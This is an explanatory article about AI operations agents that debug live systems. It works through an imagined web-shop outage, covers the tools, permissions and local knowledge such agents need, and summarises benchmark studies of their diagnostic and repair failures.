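# Limits of AI agents in unusual debugging situations: missing tools, missing permissions and unfamiliar failures

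## What an operations agent does during an incident

An operations agent is a language model that investigates, and sometimes repairs, failures in a running computer system. It works through tools, which are functions that fetch data or change something, and uses each result to decide what to request next. Engineers did this job before language models existed, and companies that run online services still keep them on call around the clock to deal with incidents, which are disruptions that someone must diagnose and end. Google calls the profession site reliability engineering (SRE), and several of the new products have "SRE" in their names.

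By the end of March 2026, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had made its DevOps Agent generally available for systems in its own cloud, in Microsoft's and on customers' premises. Microsoft offers an Azure SRE Agent, and Google runs an agent called AI Operator on its own services. Any of these agents can fail to resolve an unusual incident. It may have no tool that reaches the evidence, lack permission to act, not know how the particular system behaves, or face a failure unlike any it has encountered. These causes look much the same from the outside because the service stays down in each case. This section first describes what happens when nothing is missing.

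An imaginary web shop runs on three programs: a storefront, a checkout service, and a payment service that uses a database. At 14:02 the team releases version 2.31 of the payment service, which has a bug. Whenever a bank declines a card, the service fails to release the database connection it was using, and it has only fifty. The shop works normally at first, but declined cards use up the connections one by one, and by 14:19 none are left. From then on, every customer who presses "pay" waits ten seconds and gets an error page.

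### Detection and the grouping of alerts

Nobody at the shop has noticed yet. What will tell them is telemetry, the data a system emits about itself, which OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer* divides into metrics, logs and traces. A metric is a number aggregated over a period of time:

`14:21 checkout error_rate=0.41`

So 41 per cent of requests to the checkout service failed in that minute. A log is a timestamped message from one component:

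`14:20:47 payment ERROR no free database connection after 10000 ms trace=7f3a`

And a trace records the path of a single request through every service it touches, with the time it spent in each:

`trace=7f3a storefront 10.06s > checkout 10.04s > payment 10.00s > database (not reached)`

The metric shows that customers are suffering and when the problem began, but not why. The log line offers a partial explanation, limited to what one component recorded. OpenTelemetry notes that logs alone usually lack context, such as where a call came from. The trace supplies that context and shows that checkout spent nearly all of its ten seconds waiting for payment.

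At 14:21 an alert fires under a rule the shop's engineers wrote, because the checkout error rate has stayed above five per cent for two minutes. Such rules catch only the failures that someone anticipated. *AI in SRE*, a white paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues on Google's own practice, describes a system called Detectr, which is meant to catch the rest by clustering complaints from support tickets, forums and social media into outage reports. A shorter account by Malesevic and Heiser, with the same main title, describes alerts that fire when a service departs from its regular behaviour instead of when it crosses a fixed threshold.

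Within a minute, three more alerts follow the first, for slow payments, a drop in orders and a full support queue. All four have the same cause, so investigating them separately would waste effort. In SE Radio's *Birol Yildiz on Building an Agentic AI SRE*, Yildiz, who heads the German incident-response company iLert, explained how its product handles such alerts. A stronger agent maps in advance which services depend on which, and a cheap model uses the map to recognise alerts that may be related. Google gives a comparable system about two minutes to attach recent releases, related anomalies and similar past incidents to an alert before a person sees it. According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, that system has read-only access.

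### Diagnosis and the agent's loop

Google's *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter written for human engineers, describes diagnosis as repeatedly forming and testing hypotheses. The engineer looks at the system, lists possible causes, and tests each one by comparing it with the evidence or by making a controlled change and observing the result.

During an incident, an agent works through tool calls. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the process for Claude, the company's model. The surrounding program, or harness, sends the model the problem and a list of tools with the inputs each one takes. The model replies with a structured request: a tool's name and its arguments. The harness runs the operation, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back. This cycle repeats until the model replies without a request or the harness reaches a limit. The model sees only a tool's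 description and result, so a log search that silently drops half the entries would look complete to the model. *ReAct* (2022), an early paper on the method, established the pattern of alternating written reasoning, which has no effect outside the model, with actions that return an observation.

In the shop, the model first asks for errors by service, and the result points to checkout and payment. It asks for one failed request, receives trace 7f3a, and then checks the payment logs, which contain the message about connections. Next it requests the number of connections in use since noon, which rises in steps from just after 14:02 and reaches fifty at 14:19. A list of the day's changes shows the payment release at 14:02 and a new storefront banner at 14:15. The banner is closer in time to the failure, but connections began rising thirteen minutes before the banner appeared. The model reads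 the code that changed between versions 2.30 and 2.31 and finds the missing line at 14:26.

People on call work in much the same way. Google's chapter recommends asking what touched a system last, since a working system tends to keep working until something acts on it. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a 2026 talk about his work as a reliability engineer at Anthropic, Alex Palcuie describes giving Claude two of these routines: following one request across several clouds by its trace number, and listing what changed around the time the trouble began. He treats these changes as possible causes, and has to stop the model from declaring a root cause when it has found three candidates.

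Unlike an ordinary script, an agent doesn't follow steps in an order fixed beforehand. Yildiz illustrated this with an incident at iLert. Outside testers had found a security hole in the company's public status pages, and the engineers closed it with a network rule that was too broad and cut off the service that supplies the pages' metrics from its own database. An agent in this position receives only a vague report that "metrics" have stopped, and many of the company's services involve metrics. It looks for services with plausible names, then for log messages about an unreachable database, then for recent code changes. No runbook (a written procedure for a known kind of incident) would have covered the case. Yildiz sells the product and told much of the story in the conditional, so the example illustrates the method but is weak evidence of the agent's skill.

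### Fault, error and failure

So far, "cause" has covered several things that the engineering literature names separately. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's total state, whether or not users can perceive it, that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause of an error, and it stays dormant until something activates it.

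In the shop, the fault is the missing line of code, which lies dormant until the first card is declined. The error is the growing number of stuck connections in the payment service, which build up for a quarter of an hour without customers noticing. The failure is the halt in payments at 14:19.

The failure of one component then acts as a fault for the next. Checkout contains no defect, but its logs fill with errors because the service it relies on has stopped responding. An agent that blames the first program in which it finds errors will therefore often blame one that is only affected by a failure elsewhere. The word "adjudged" belongs in the definition because deciding which cause counts as the fault takes judgment. Someone could equally call it a fault that the payment service has no time limit after which it reclaims a stuck connection. Avižienis and colleagues note that later examination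 often traces system failures to several faults that existed at the same time.

### Ending the harm

At 14:26 the agent has an explanation for the failure, but customers still cannot pay. Mitigation, an action that ends the harm to users, is separate from diagnosis and can come before it. Google tells its engineers that in a major outage they should first get the system working as well as it can, for example by redirecting traffic or switching off a subsystem, and save the logs so they can look for the root cause later. The faulty code is usually fixed offline, after service has returned.

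Returning to version 2.30 would end the harm in the shop even if nobody ever found the missing line, and at 14:23 the timing alone would have justified trying it. Restarting the payment service would also end the harm, by freeing all fifty connections. But the defective version would still be running, and at the same rate of declined cards the shop would be down again after seventeen minutes. However, Papapanagiotou and colleagues point out that when dozens of changes ship in quick succession, going back to an older version can also remove security patches and repairs that arrived in between.

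A person usually has to approve an agent's proposed action before it is carried out. Microsoft's *Optimizing Azure Reliability using Azure SRE Agent*, a training exercise about a product catalogue that begins to return server errors, puts an "approve" stage between "propose" and "execute". AWS began to show proposed mitigations inside the investigation on 27 July 2026. AWS's *What's new* records that on 25 August it let users order the agent to carry out operations, with those that create or modify resources disabled by default. Google's AI Operator needs an engineer's consent for critical operations but handles minor incidents alone, so it occupies two levels of the company's five-level autonomy scale. It sends its requests to a separate gateway instead of acting on the system directly. The gateway makes a trial run, confirms that the action concerns an open incident and checks for other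 actions under way.

The shop's engineer approves the rollback at 14:28, and by 14:31 the old version is running everywhere. After an action, AI Operator waits for a set period to verify the result. If the alert clears, its work is finished; if not, it opens a new investigation. The wait has to be long enough for the fault to reappear. A restart would also have returned the shop's error rate to normal, and a ten-minute check would have passed it, because the leak takes seventeen minutes to show up in the error rate. An agent that also watched the connection count would notice it rising in steps again much sooner.

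Once the pressure is off, the team turns to prevention and writes a postmortem, an account of what went wrong, how they traced and fixed it, and how to stop it from recurring. Palcuie insists that there is never just one root cause. The shop's list might include the missing line, the lack of a test using a declined card, and a release that went to every server at once. It should also include the lack of an alert on the connections, because such an alert would catch the next leak, whatever its cause. Agents help write the postmortem. Palcuie gives Claude the incident's chat channel, the meeting transcript and a template, and tells it to leave a to-do for a person wherever it is unsure. His team does not treat the document as official until people have settled every to-do.

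### The four things an agent needs

The rescue of the shop depended on tools, permission, local knowledge and reasoning, and a different incident could have lacked any of them.

An agent needs tools both to find the evidence and to apply the remedy. According to Google's white paper, its agents use telemetry, maps of service dependencies, records of past incidents, written procedures, and a catalogue of the available tools and their effects. Tools can only retrieve data that exists, so if the payment service had never recorded its connection count, no query would have shown the staircase pattern.

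Permission is the right, granted by the system's owners, to use a tool on a given target. If an agent lacks permission, the tool exists but the system refuses the call. According to Microsoft's *Run modes*, an agent needs both access to the resource and any approval the customer's settings require before it acts. By default, Microsoft's agents can only read. Microsoft's *Execute mitigations* explains that customers grant them the right to make changes for a single resource, a group of resources or a whole subscription. An agent with reader rights must request an administrator's authorisation to restart a service, according to Microsoft.

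Local knowledge means facts about one system that general training does not supply. According to Google's chapter on troubleshooting, the work depends on both a general method and a solid knowledge of the system, and using the method alone is slower and less effective. On SE Radio, Yildiz gave the example of a service that hits its limits every midnight, and sometimes crashes, because scheduled jobs run then. An agent can keep such a fact in a memory file, but someone or something must first record it.

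The agent has to reason about what its tools return. In the shop example, that meant recognizing that checkout was failing because of a problem elsewhere, and not ruling out the release as the cause just because the first failure came seventeen minutes later.

Each shortage has its own remedy, as some variants of the checkout incident show.

| What is missing | A variant of the checkout incident | What would help |
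|---|---|---|
| Tool or data | Nobody records the connection count, so the leak stays invisible | Record the data and connect a tool that reads it |
| Permission | The agent identifies the release but cannot undo it | Grant a limited right, or have someone who holds the right act |
| Local knowledge | Version 2.31 also changed how the shop stores orders, and 2.30 cannot read the new form | Write the fact down, or ask the engineer who knows it |
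| Reasoning | The agent blames the banner of 14:15 | Test the rival explanation, use a stronger model, or bring in a person |

An agent can have more than one of these shortages at once, and fixing only one may do damage. Suppose the agent has read-only access and does not know about the new order format. It proposes a rollback but cannot carry it out, so everyone sees the lack of permission as the obstacle. If the owners then give it permission, the agent will restore a version that cannot read the last half-hour of orders.

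The four can be present to different degrees, as in a case from Palcuie's own work. On New Year's Eve 2025 server errors were rising on Claude Opus 4.5, and he asked Claude to investigate. Its tools included the company's data warehouse and code. It also had local knowledge from two files, one that Palcuie had written about the life of a request and one shared across the company about the important tables. Claude found that the errors came from image processing and that each failing request carried exactly 22 images. It then looked into who was sending them and found about 200 accounts, out of some 4,000 created in the same window. The rest had been idle since 28 December. Claude concluded that this was fraud. Palcuie said that on his own he would only have filed a bug for the API team. Claude could not see personal data about the account holders, which Palcuie had no right to see either,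 and the next step belonged to the colleagues who deal with account abuse.

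## Failures that occur even with full access: wrong causes and late repairs

In his March 2026 talk in London, Palcuie described how Claude found more in the data on New Year's Eve than the engineer who had asked it for help. He also described another kind of outage at Anthropic, which Claude misdiagnosed every time he asked about it. Nothing in his account suggests that Claude lacked any tool, permission or data.

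### The lost cache

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on all the earlier ones. For every token, the model computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which never change afterwards. A naive program would recompute them at each step, so by the thousandth token it would have processed the first one a thousand times. Real systems instead save the keys and values in a key-value cache. They first fill the cache by processing the whole prompt in one large parallel pass, called prefill. Then they generate the answer token by token, reusing the cache at each step.

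According to Palcuie, this cache can run to gigabytes and breaks easily. When it fails, the servers have to prefill a great many prompts again, which takes computing power that nobody had set aside. The number of prefill requests jumps, the servers fall behind, and users get errors. On his graph, requests roughly doubled at exactly the moment the errors appeared, and later the two lines dropped together. (The published transcript labels the first line "filter requests", very probably a mishearing of "prefill requests".)

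Each time, Claude answered that request volume had increased, so this was a capacity problem that needed more servers. That is a reasonable reading of two lines on a graph, because a rush of customers would also raise requests and errors together. Querying the number of requests arriving from customers could separate the two explanations. If real demand had caused the surge, that number would have doubled too. After a cache failure, it stays roughly level, apart from retries, while the work behind each request grows. Extra servers might absorb some of that work, but they would not repair the cache.

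Palcuie corrected Claude six or seven times. With the correction written into CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the model, Claude recognised this outage, but it went on confusing correlation with causation in what he called "the other 99 situations". The note gives Claude one piece of local knowledge, that at Anthropic this shape often means a lost cache, but not the habit of asking what else could have moved both lines. An engineer misled once by such a graph may distrust the next one, even if it is about a database. Palcuie grants that people struggle with the same temptation every day, but he worries that a new colleague will hear "capacity problem" from Claude and go off to look for servers.

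This is one engineer's recollection. The engineer gives no count of outages and names no model version, and the "99" is a figure of speech. Measuring how often agents name the wrong cause requires planting faults with known causes.

### Right answers without the evidence

*Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 754 planted failures, first released in March 2026 and revised since. It uses two demonstration applications, Online Boutique with 11 services and Train Ticket with 41. Both run on Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing programs across a group of machines. For each case, the researchers broke something, checked that the failure had occurred, and recorded what twelve diagnostic tools returned. The agent under test queries this recording, so every agent gets the same evidence. The researchers kept a case only if the recording contained all the facts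 needed for the diagnosis, so a missing log cannot explain a wrong answer.

The agent receives a description of the symptom and a list of permitted component names and fault types. It may take 20 steps, and its answer counts only if both the component and the fault type are right. Eleven models averaged 0.59 on Online Boutique and 0.49 on Train Ticket. GLM-5.1, an open-weight model, scored highest on Online Boutique, with 0.78, and GPT-5 scored highest on Train Ticket, with 0.68. On Train Ticket, GPT-5 solved 88 per cent of the easy cases, 89 per cent of the medium ones and none of the hard ones. In the hard cases, the researchers had slowed the network or overloaded a processor. Every program can then appear healthy while many of them slow down, and the agent has to work out where the slowness began. The best model on these cases, Qwen3.5-Plus, solved 29 per cent. GPT-5 and several of the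 other models now have successors, so the exact scores will be out of date.

Wang and colleagues also wrote down, for each case, which facts a complete investigation establishes. In one of them, customers could not reach the currency service. Kubernetes routes traffic to whichever programs carry the labels that a "selector" demands. This selector demanded two, `app=currencyservice` and `env=production`, and the running program carried only the first. A complete investigation finds that the service has no programs behind it (M1). It then either reads both the selector (M2) and the program's labels (M3), or opens a configuration file that shows the two together (M4):

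`M1 and (M4 or (M2 and M3))`

If an agent finds no programs behind the service, reads the selector and answers "selector mismatch", its answer is correct, but it hasn't checked the labels.

GPT-5 named the right cause with incomplete evidence in 33.1 per cent of the Online Boutique cases and 29.4 per cent of the Train Ticket cases. Since it was right in 68 per cent of cases on both, nearly half of its correct answers on Online Boutique and over two-fifths on Train Ticket lacked some of the required evidence. GPT-5 rarely gathered all the required evidence and still named the wrong cause, but Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model, did so in about a fifth of cases.

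To test whether the checklists were too strict, the researchers read 100 of the correct but incomplete investigations by hand, from three models. In 73 per cent, the agent had stopped at a revealing error message without tracing it to the setting or resource behind it. In another 22 per cent, the agent had guessed among several faults that fitted the evidence. Only 5 per cent had proved the cause in a way the checklists did not include.

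An agent can identify the right cause without proving it, just as an experienced engineer recognises some faults from a single log line. The missing proof matters once the agent has to repair something. In one Train Ticket case, the login service could not connect to its database. The agent found port 34001 in the configuration, confirmed that connections to it failed, and correctly reported that the port was wrong. It never looked up the port the database listens on, 3306, which it would have needed to write the correction. In another case, a service's response time rose from about 2 milliseconds to 4 seconds. The agent correctly blamed an artificial delay in the code without opening the code, which contained a three-second pause. "Artificial delay" was on the list of permitted answers, and a correct guess would be harder in a real incident, where there is no such list.

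A different harness closes much of the evidence gap. GLM-5.1 gathered all the evidence needed in 38 per cent of the Train Ticket cases in a plain ReAct loop, and in 81 per cent inside Codex, OpenAI's harness for coding agents, with up to 50 tool calls allowed in both. Accuracy rose less, from 0.55 to 0.67, so a third of the diagnoses were still wrong.

Wang and colleagues also tried something close to Palcuie's written correction by giving three models the records of three earlier, successful investigations with similar symptoms. Average accuracy rose from 0.70 to 0.79 on Online Boutique but fell from 0.58 to 0.56 on Train Ticket. They point out that similar symptoms can have different causes, so a record may describe the wrong fault and leave out the check that the present one needs. The cache outage could mislead in the same way, since it looks like a rush of customers.

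### Three ways to miss the cause

Evaluators cannot tell from a wrong answer where an investigation went wrong unless someone has recorded the correct path beforehand. In *Beyond Fault Localization*, published in August 2026, Lu, Fang and colleagues recorded that path for 500 incidents on Train Ticket, tracing how each fault spread from the faulty service to the one that raised the alarm. They then ran ten combinations of model and agent framework on all 500 incidents, which produced 5,000 recorded investigations, known as trajectories.

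The agent's main task was to name the faulty service, but not the type of fault. Within the same framework, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this in 90.0 per cent of incidents and Qwen3.5-Plus in 79.2 per cent. Even when agents named the right service, they again explained the failure only partly. In those investigations, no combination of model and framework averaged more than 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1 for reconstructing the links along which the fault spread. Among agents that worked step by step, failed investigations took longer than successful ones.

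Two of the researchers manually reviewed the 154 failures of these two models and sorted what they found into three categories. In an omission, the agent never fetched decisive evidence that was available, while in a misreading it fetched the evidence but misinterpreted it. The third category, which they call general reasoning, covers failures not tied to one piece of evidence, such as sticking with an early idea or inventing a cause.

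Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026), in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, offer finer definitions. Their catalogue, from January 2026, lists sixteen reasoning failures:

- Confused provenance means blaming the component that shows the symptom instead of the one that causes it.
- Spurious causal attribution is a claim of cause and effect that neither the alerts nor the map of the system supports.
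- Anchoring bias means settling on one hypothesis too early and neglecting the others.
- Failure to update belief means keeping a claim that later evidence contradicts.
- A metric interpretation error is a mistake about what a number measures.

If Claude mistook a count of prefill requests for a count of customers' requests, it misread the metric and then named the wrong cause in its cache diagnosis.

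Riddell and colleagues wrote the list after reading 30 outputs, then refined it over seven more batches of 20. They used GPT-5 to label about 3,000 more outputs with it, and when two of the authors checked 30 of these, agreement was high. The measurements are more dated than the definitions because the models tested were older open-weight ones such as Llama 3.3 and Qwen 3. The best of them included the full correct cause in its top three guesses in 36 per cent of attempts on one set of faults and 9 per cent on the other.

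The table lists some of the failures that Lu and colleagues counted, illustrated with the web shop from the first section. Each percentage is the share of a model's failed investigations that showed that failure, and one investigation can show several.

| Failure | How it would look in the shop | Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3.5-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission: no comparison with a healthy period | The agent never checks how many connections are normal | 26.0% | 51.9% |
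| Omission: resource not examined | The agent reads error messages but never requests the connection count | 34.0% | 63.5% |
| Misreading: loudest signal blamed | The agent blames checkout because checkout logs the most errors | 42.0% | 32.7% |
| Misreading: meaning of the data mistaken | The agent takes checkout's ten-second wait for slowness in checkout itself | 86.0% | 61.5% |
| Reasoning: early idea kept | The agent holds to the 14:15 banner after learning that connections rose earlier | 28.0% | 34.6% |

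Sonnet 4.6 failed about half as often as Qwen3.5-Plus (50 times against 104), so comparing them requires counts rather than shares of failures. Qwen left resources unexamined in about 66 of its 500 investigations, and Sonnet did so in about 17. The difference in mistaken meanings was much smaller, with about 64 cases for Qwen and 43 for Sonnet. In this pair, the stronger model avoided most of the failures to look but a smaller share of the failures to understand. But in 82 per cent of Sonnet's failures, the answer included a cause outside the study's fixed list of states, compared with 20.2 per cent of Qwen's.

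Lu and colleagues built DiagGuard, a prototype remedy for the three families of failure, and added it to existing agents through prompts and tools. Before the first query, one component gives the agent a profile of the data's contents, and another prompts it to check itself for the usual omissions and misreadings. When the agent drafts a verdict, a further check makes it reconcile the verdict with the evidence it has gathered. In one incident with a failing disk, the unaided agent had focused on an advertising service that is always noisy, but with DiagGuard it checked the storage layer and found the fault.

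DiagGuard raised accuracy in all fourteen tested combinations of agent, model and test set, by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points. The agent with the largest gain started at 3.5 per cent. More typically, accuracy averaged over five runs rose from 43.5 to 52.5 per cent, but the agent processed 80 per cent more text per incident. In the main comparison, the share of runs in which agents gave up on a source of evidence after an error or an empty result fell from 15.1 to 4.7 per cent. Mistaken meanings did not become less common (11.8 per cent before and 13.6 after, a difference that could be due to chance). These tests used Qwen3.5-Plus and Doubao-Seed 2.0 Pro. The researchers did not try DiagGuard on Sonnet 4.6. It might help less there, because mistaken meanings were that model's most common failure in the table.

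### Sixty faults in an hour

Agents can also repair many faults when a prepared test presents them one at a time. On SREGym, an earlier benchmark of this kind, the best agents mitigated up to 78.5 per cent of faults. Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) cite this figure in *SRE-Marathon* but object that an on-call engineer's work is less orderly, because alerts arrive unsorted, several faults overlap, and mistakes accumulate over an hour. Their September 2026 test puts an agent in charge of a running application with simulated customers while a program introduces faults on a schedule.

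About sixty faults start within an hour, four times as often at the end as at the beginning, followed by half an hour with no new ones. On average about six faults are active at once, with ten or eleven at the peak. Many are crude, such as a cut network link. Others are plausible code changes that pass the service's own tests, such as a price check that reads only the whole-number part of a price and so rejects anything under a dollar. The schedule removes each fault after four to twelve minutes. Nobody tells the agent that a fault has begun. Every two minutes the harness restarts the agent with all the alerts so far and the agent's own saved notes, then stops it after 110 seconds.

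The agent has 19 tools. Ten read alerts, metrics, logs, traces, source code and the state of the system, and one files reports. The other eight let the agent make repairs by restarting a program, returning it to its previous version, running more copies of it, changing a setting or a feature switch, or writing, building and releasing a patch. The agent must report an incident before attempting any repair for it other than a restart. Three operations, including reading secrets, are forbidden, and no agent attempted any of them. Commercial agents start with much narrower permissions.

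The scoring uses four yes-or-no facts, each 1 or 0. For each fault, *a* is 1 if the agent assigned at least one of the fault's alerts to a matching incident in its report. *b* is 1 if it named exactly the faulty service and the faulty item, such as the release or the setting. *c* is 1 if one of its actions ended the fault while the fault was still active. For the whole run, *d* is 1 if the agent attempted a forbidden operation, which halves the score.

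`score = 100 × (1 − d/2) × average over all faults of (a + ab + abc)/3`

Suppose an agent assigns a fault's alerts to an incident (*a* = 1) and names the right service but the wrong item in it (*b* = 0). It restarts the service, and the errors stop but return a few minutes later (*c* = 0). The fault scores (1 + 0 + 0)/3, or one third. If the errors had stayed away, *c* would be 1, but the score would still be one third because the terms are multiplied, so a repair without a correct diagnosis earns no credit.

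Tian and colleagues compared ten methods. Nine use a language model, and each of these ran once with Kimi K2.5 and once with GPT-5.6 Luna on each of three applications. The table shows five of the results. Codex and Claude Code are only the harnesses, and the model each one used is named beside it.

| Method | Faults grouped | Located | Repaired | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-agent, Kimi K2.5 | 77.5% | 49.1% | 1.7% | 41.3 |
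| Runbook, no language model | 65.8% | 36.4% | 2.4% | 33.5 |
| ReAct, Kimi K2.5 | 69.4% | 7.9% | 0.6% | 25.4 |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.2% | 13.8% | 2.3% | 20.4 |
| Claude Code, GPT-5.6 Luna | 40.7% | 7.0% | 0% | 14.3 |

Keep-agent had the best score, 41.3 out of 100, almost all of it for grouping alerts and locating faults. It groups alerts by fixed rules and calls a model once every two minutes for the rest. The second-best score went to a script that looks up each alert in a table and carries out the one action listed there. The script also had the highest repair rate, 2.4 per cent. Only Keep-agent took any fault through all three stages, once with Kimi K2.5 and twice with GPT-5.6 Luna.

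Two runs with the same kind of fault show how small the margin was between a timely repair and a late one. In each, a service's configuration pointed to a faulty program image, and the fix was to roll back to the previous version. On Online Boutique, the fault began at minute 62 and Keep-agent ordered the rollback at minute 65. The service recovered by minute 70, two minutes before the schedule would have removed the fault. On Astronomy Shop, Claude Code also identified the affected service, but it then tried two configuration changes that had no effect and a patch that the safety layer refused, before ordering the right rollback at minute 52. The schedule removed the fault at minute 54, before the rollback could take effect, so the agent got no credit for a repair.

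It is harder to establish whether the agents helped users. Tian and colleagues measured failed and slow requests as a percentage of those in a run without an agent, so 100 means no difference and higher figures mean more failed or slow requests. The results range from 77.4 to 150.5, but chance differences between live runs evidently account for part of the spread. One agent that never carried out an action scored 92.8, and another scored 124.3 after only five actions in three runs.

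### Lack of time or lack of skill

A repair rate of 2.4 per cent could mean that agents cannot repair such faults, or that the test gave them no chance to. Tian and colleagues chose two mid-priced models, neither of them the most capable available, reasoning that teams with large volumes of alerts have to watch costs. They kept each run under eight dollars. They also set the rate at sixty faults an hour to strain the agents, and do not claim that this rate is normal.

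The faults' short duration matters at least as much. Methods that grouped alerts well took about three minutes to first report a fault. Methods that repaired any faults had median repair times of seven to thirteen minutes, measured from the start of the fault. A fault that the schedule removed after five minutes was therefore almost impossible to repair in time, however good the diagnosis. Real faults seldom disappear on a schedule, so in a real outage Claude Code's late rollback would still have ended the harm, though later than necessary.

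The researchers also ran the ReAct agent with Kimi K2.5 under lighter load, injecting five or ten faults and leaving each in place until the end of the run. The agent repaired 50 per cent of the faults in the five-fault runs, 18.3 per cent in the ten-fault runs and 0.6 per cent in the sixty-fault runs. The share of faults it grouped correctly fell much less, from 80.0 to 72.8 to 69.4 per cent. The near-zero repair rate in the sixty-fault runs therefore largely reflects the conditions, since the same model with the same kind of loop can repair such faults when it has time.

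Early removal cannot explain the drop between five faults and ten, because all of those faults stayed in place. Across six runs of each kind, 15 of 30 faults were repaired in the five-fault runs and 11 of 60 in the ten-fault runs. Total repairs fell even though there were twice as many faults, perhaps because the additional faults interfered with repairing the others. In the sixty-fault runs, for example, the ReAct agent went from about 4 incident reports per two-minute session to more than 35 as faults accumulated, while its queries rose only from 9 to 14 and its repair attempts stayed rare. Tian and colleagues caution that the short runs also differed from the long ones in their fault schedules, their machines and the interval between sessions. The comparison therefore indicates the direction of load's effect but cannot isolate its size.

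The agents also lacked skill at making repairs. In the sixty-fault runs, 44 of the ReAct agent's 46 actions were on faults it never repaired. Most methods that acted chose the right service more often than not but then applied a remedy that did not fit, like Claude Code's two configuration changes. More time did not solve this. When ten faults were left in place, the most common outcome, for 56 per cent of them, was an action that failed to repair the fault.

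In the five-fault runs, the agent repaired half of the faults but correctly located only a fifth. Part of the gap comes from strict scoring, which counts a diagnosis as wrong if it describes the right cause in unlisted words. But some repairs also work without a diagnosis, as returning to version 2.30 would have done in the shop. An agent that is poor at finding causes can still be useful if it tries a safe rollback early and checks the result, roughly as the second-place script does.

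Tian and colleagues did not run the sixty-fault schedule with a frontier model, with faults that stay until someone repairs them, or with a human engineer in the agent's place.

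## Missing tools and missing data

Tian and colleagues gave their agents nineteen tools, enough to handle a fault from the first alert to the repair. A working system may offer much less, and the sensible remedy depends on what is missing.

### Five gaps

In some incidents nobody recorded the evidence. Suppose the web shop keeps only one trace in a thousand to save storage, and a customer reports that a payment went through twice. The trace of that payment is almost certainly gone.

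In other cases the evidence exists, but no tool reaches it. An engineer writing for the CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, recalls a conference call at two in the morning with eight vendors, whose dashboards each showed their own part of the system as healthy. The cause was in a subcontractor's network data, which nobody had connected to any monitoring. An agent with access to all eight vendors' dashboards would have missed it too.

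A tool can also fail without reporting an error and return an empty result that looks like good news. If the program that collects the payment service's logs crashes at 14:10, a search for errors at 14:25 finds none, just as it would for a healthy service. Roig (2025) read 900 recorded agent runs by hand for *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* and found cases of this kind. IBM's Granite 4 Small filtered a database by guessed region codes, such as "SW", got zero, and never checked whether that was correct. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of 15 scientific tools, describes calls that appear to succeed even though information is missing and neither the agent nor the user is notified.

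Sometimes the agent knows the cause but has no tool that applies the remedy. The shop's platform might offer rollbacks only through a web page built for people. A dead disk or a cut cable needs someone with hands in a data centre. (A refused action is a matter of permission instead.)

Lastly, the agent's tools can fail along with the system it is debugging. If the shop stores its logs in the same database that runs out of connections, the log search stops working at 14:19, when the agent needs it.

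### The ceiling that missing evidence sets

No model can reliably tell two faults apart if all its tools give the same readings for both. The resulting limit on diagnosis is easy to calculate.

Suppose the shop's database sometimes slows down. A failing disk causes 40 per cent of these incidents. A noisy neighbour, another program on the same machine that uses up the disk's capacity, causes the other 60 per cent. The agent can read only latency, the time each query takes, which looks identical in both cases. If the agent always blames the neighbour, it is right 60 per cent of the time. If it always blames the disk, it is right 40 per cent of the time. If it guesses at random, blaming the neighbour with 60 per cent probability and the disk with 40 per cent, it is right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52 per cent, of the time.

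More generally, let *o* stand for everything the tools show the agent and *f* for the fault. For each *o*, the agent can do no better than name the fault that most often comes with it, and it is then right in exactly those cases. Adding them up over all possible observations gives the ceiling:

`best possible accuracy = sum over o of [ the largest P(f, o) for any f ]`

Here P(f, o) is the probability that fault *f* occurs and the tools show *o*. With latency alone there is only one possible observation, so the ceiling is 0.6, the larger of 0.4 and 0.6.

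Now the shop adds a counter of disk errors. If the counter rises whenever a disk fails and at no other time, each reading points to one fault and the ceiling is 0.4 + 0.6 = 1. Real counters are less reliable, so suppose this one rises in 90 per cent of disk faults, and also in 5 per cent of the neighbour incidents because of old, harmless errors.

| What the agent sees | Disk fault | Noisy neighbour | Contribution of the best answer |
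|---|---|---|---|
| High latency, counter rising | 0.36 | 0.03 | 0.36 |
| High latency, counter flat | 0.04 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The ceiling is now 0.93. New data raises the ceiling only if some reading would change the answer, so a less informative counter might add nothing. If the counter rose in 50 per cent of disk faults and 40 per cent of neighbour incidents, the neighbour would remain the more likely cause whether the counter rose (0.24 against 0.20) or stayed flat (0.36 against 0.20), and the ceiling would stay at 0.60.

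The calculation applies to a fixed set of tools, including those that change the system. An agent that can move the neighbour to another machine gains an observation, because it can see whether the latency changes. The ceiling also applies only to identifying the cause. Moving the database to another machine would restore service in both cases, but if the disk is failing, it would still be there for whoever uses the original machine next.

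Nobody knows the highest score that the data from real incidents allows, so a score of 60 per cent could reflect a weak agent or thin data. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping only cases whose recordings contained the necessary facts. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) studies OpenRCA, a benchmark built on real telemetry. It gives an agent the correct answer to a case that an earlier agent got wrong, and the agent looks for a chain of evidence leading to that answer. If a chain exists, the evidence was in the data and the earlier agent failed to follow it. This method may overestimate how many cases an agent could have solved, since evidence is easier to find when the answer is known, and the paper does not treat the audit as proof that an agent could have identified the cause unaided. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) tests the limits of the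 data more directly by removing one kind of signal at a time and measuring which diagnoses remain possible, but its telemetry comes from AI agents rather than from online services.

### When the needed tool is absent

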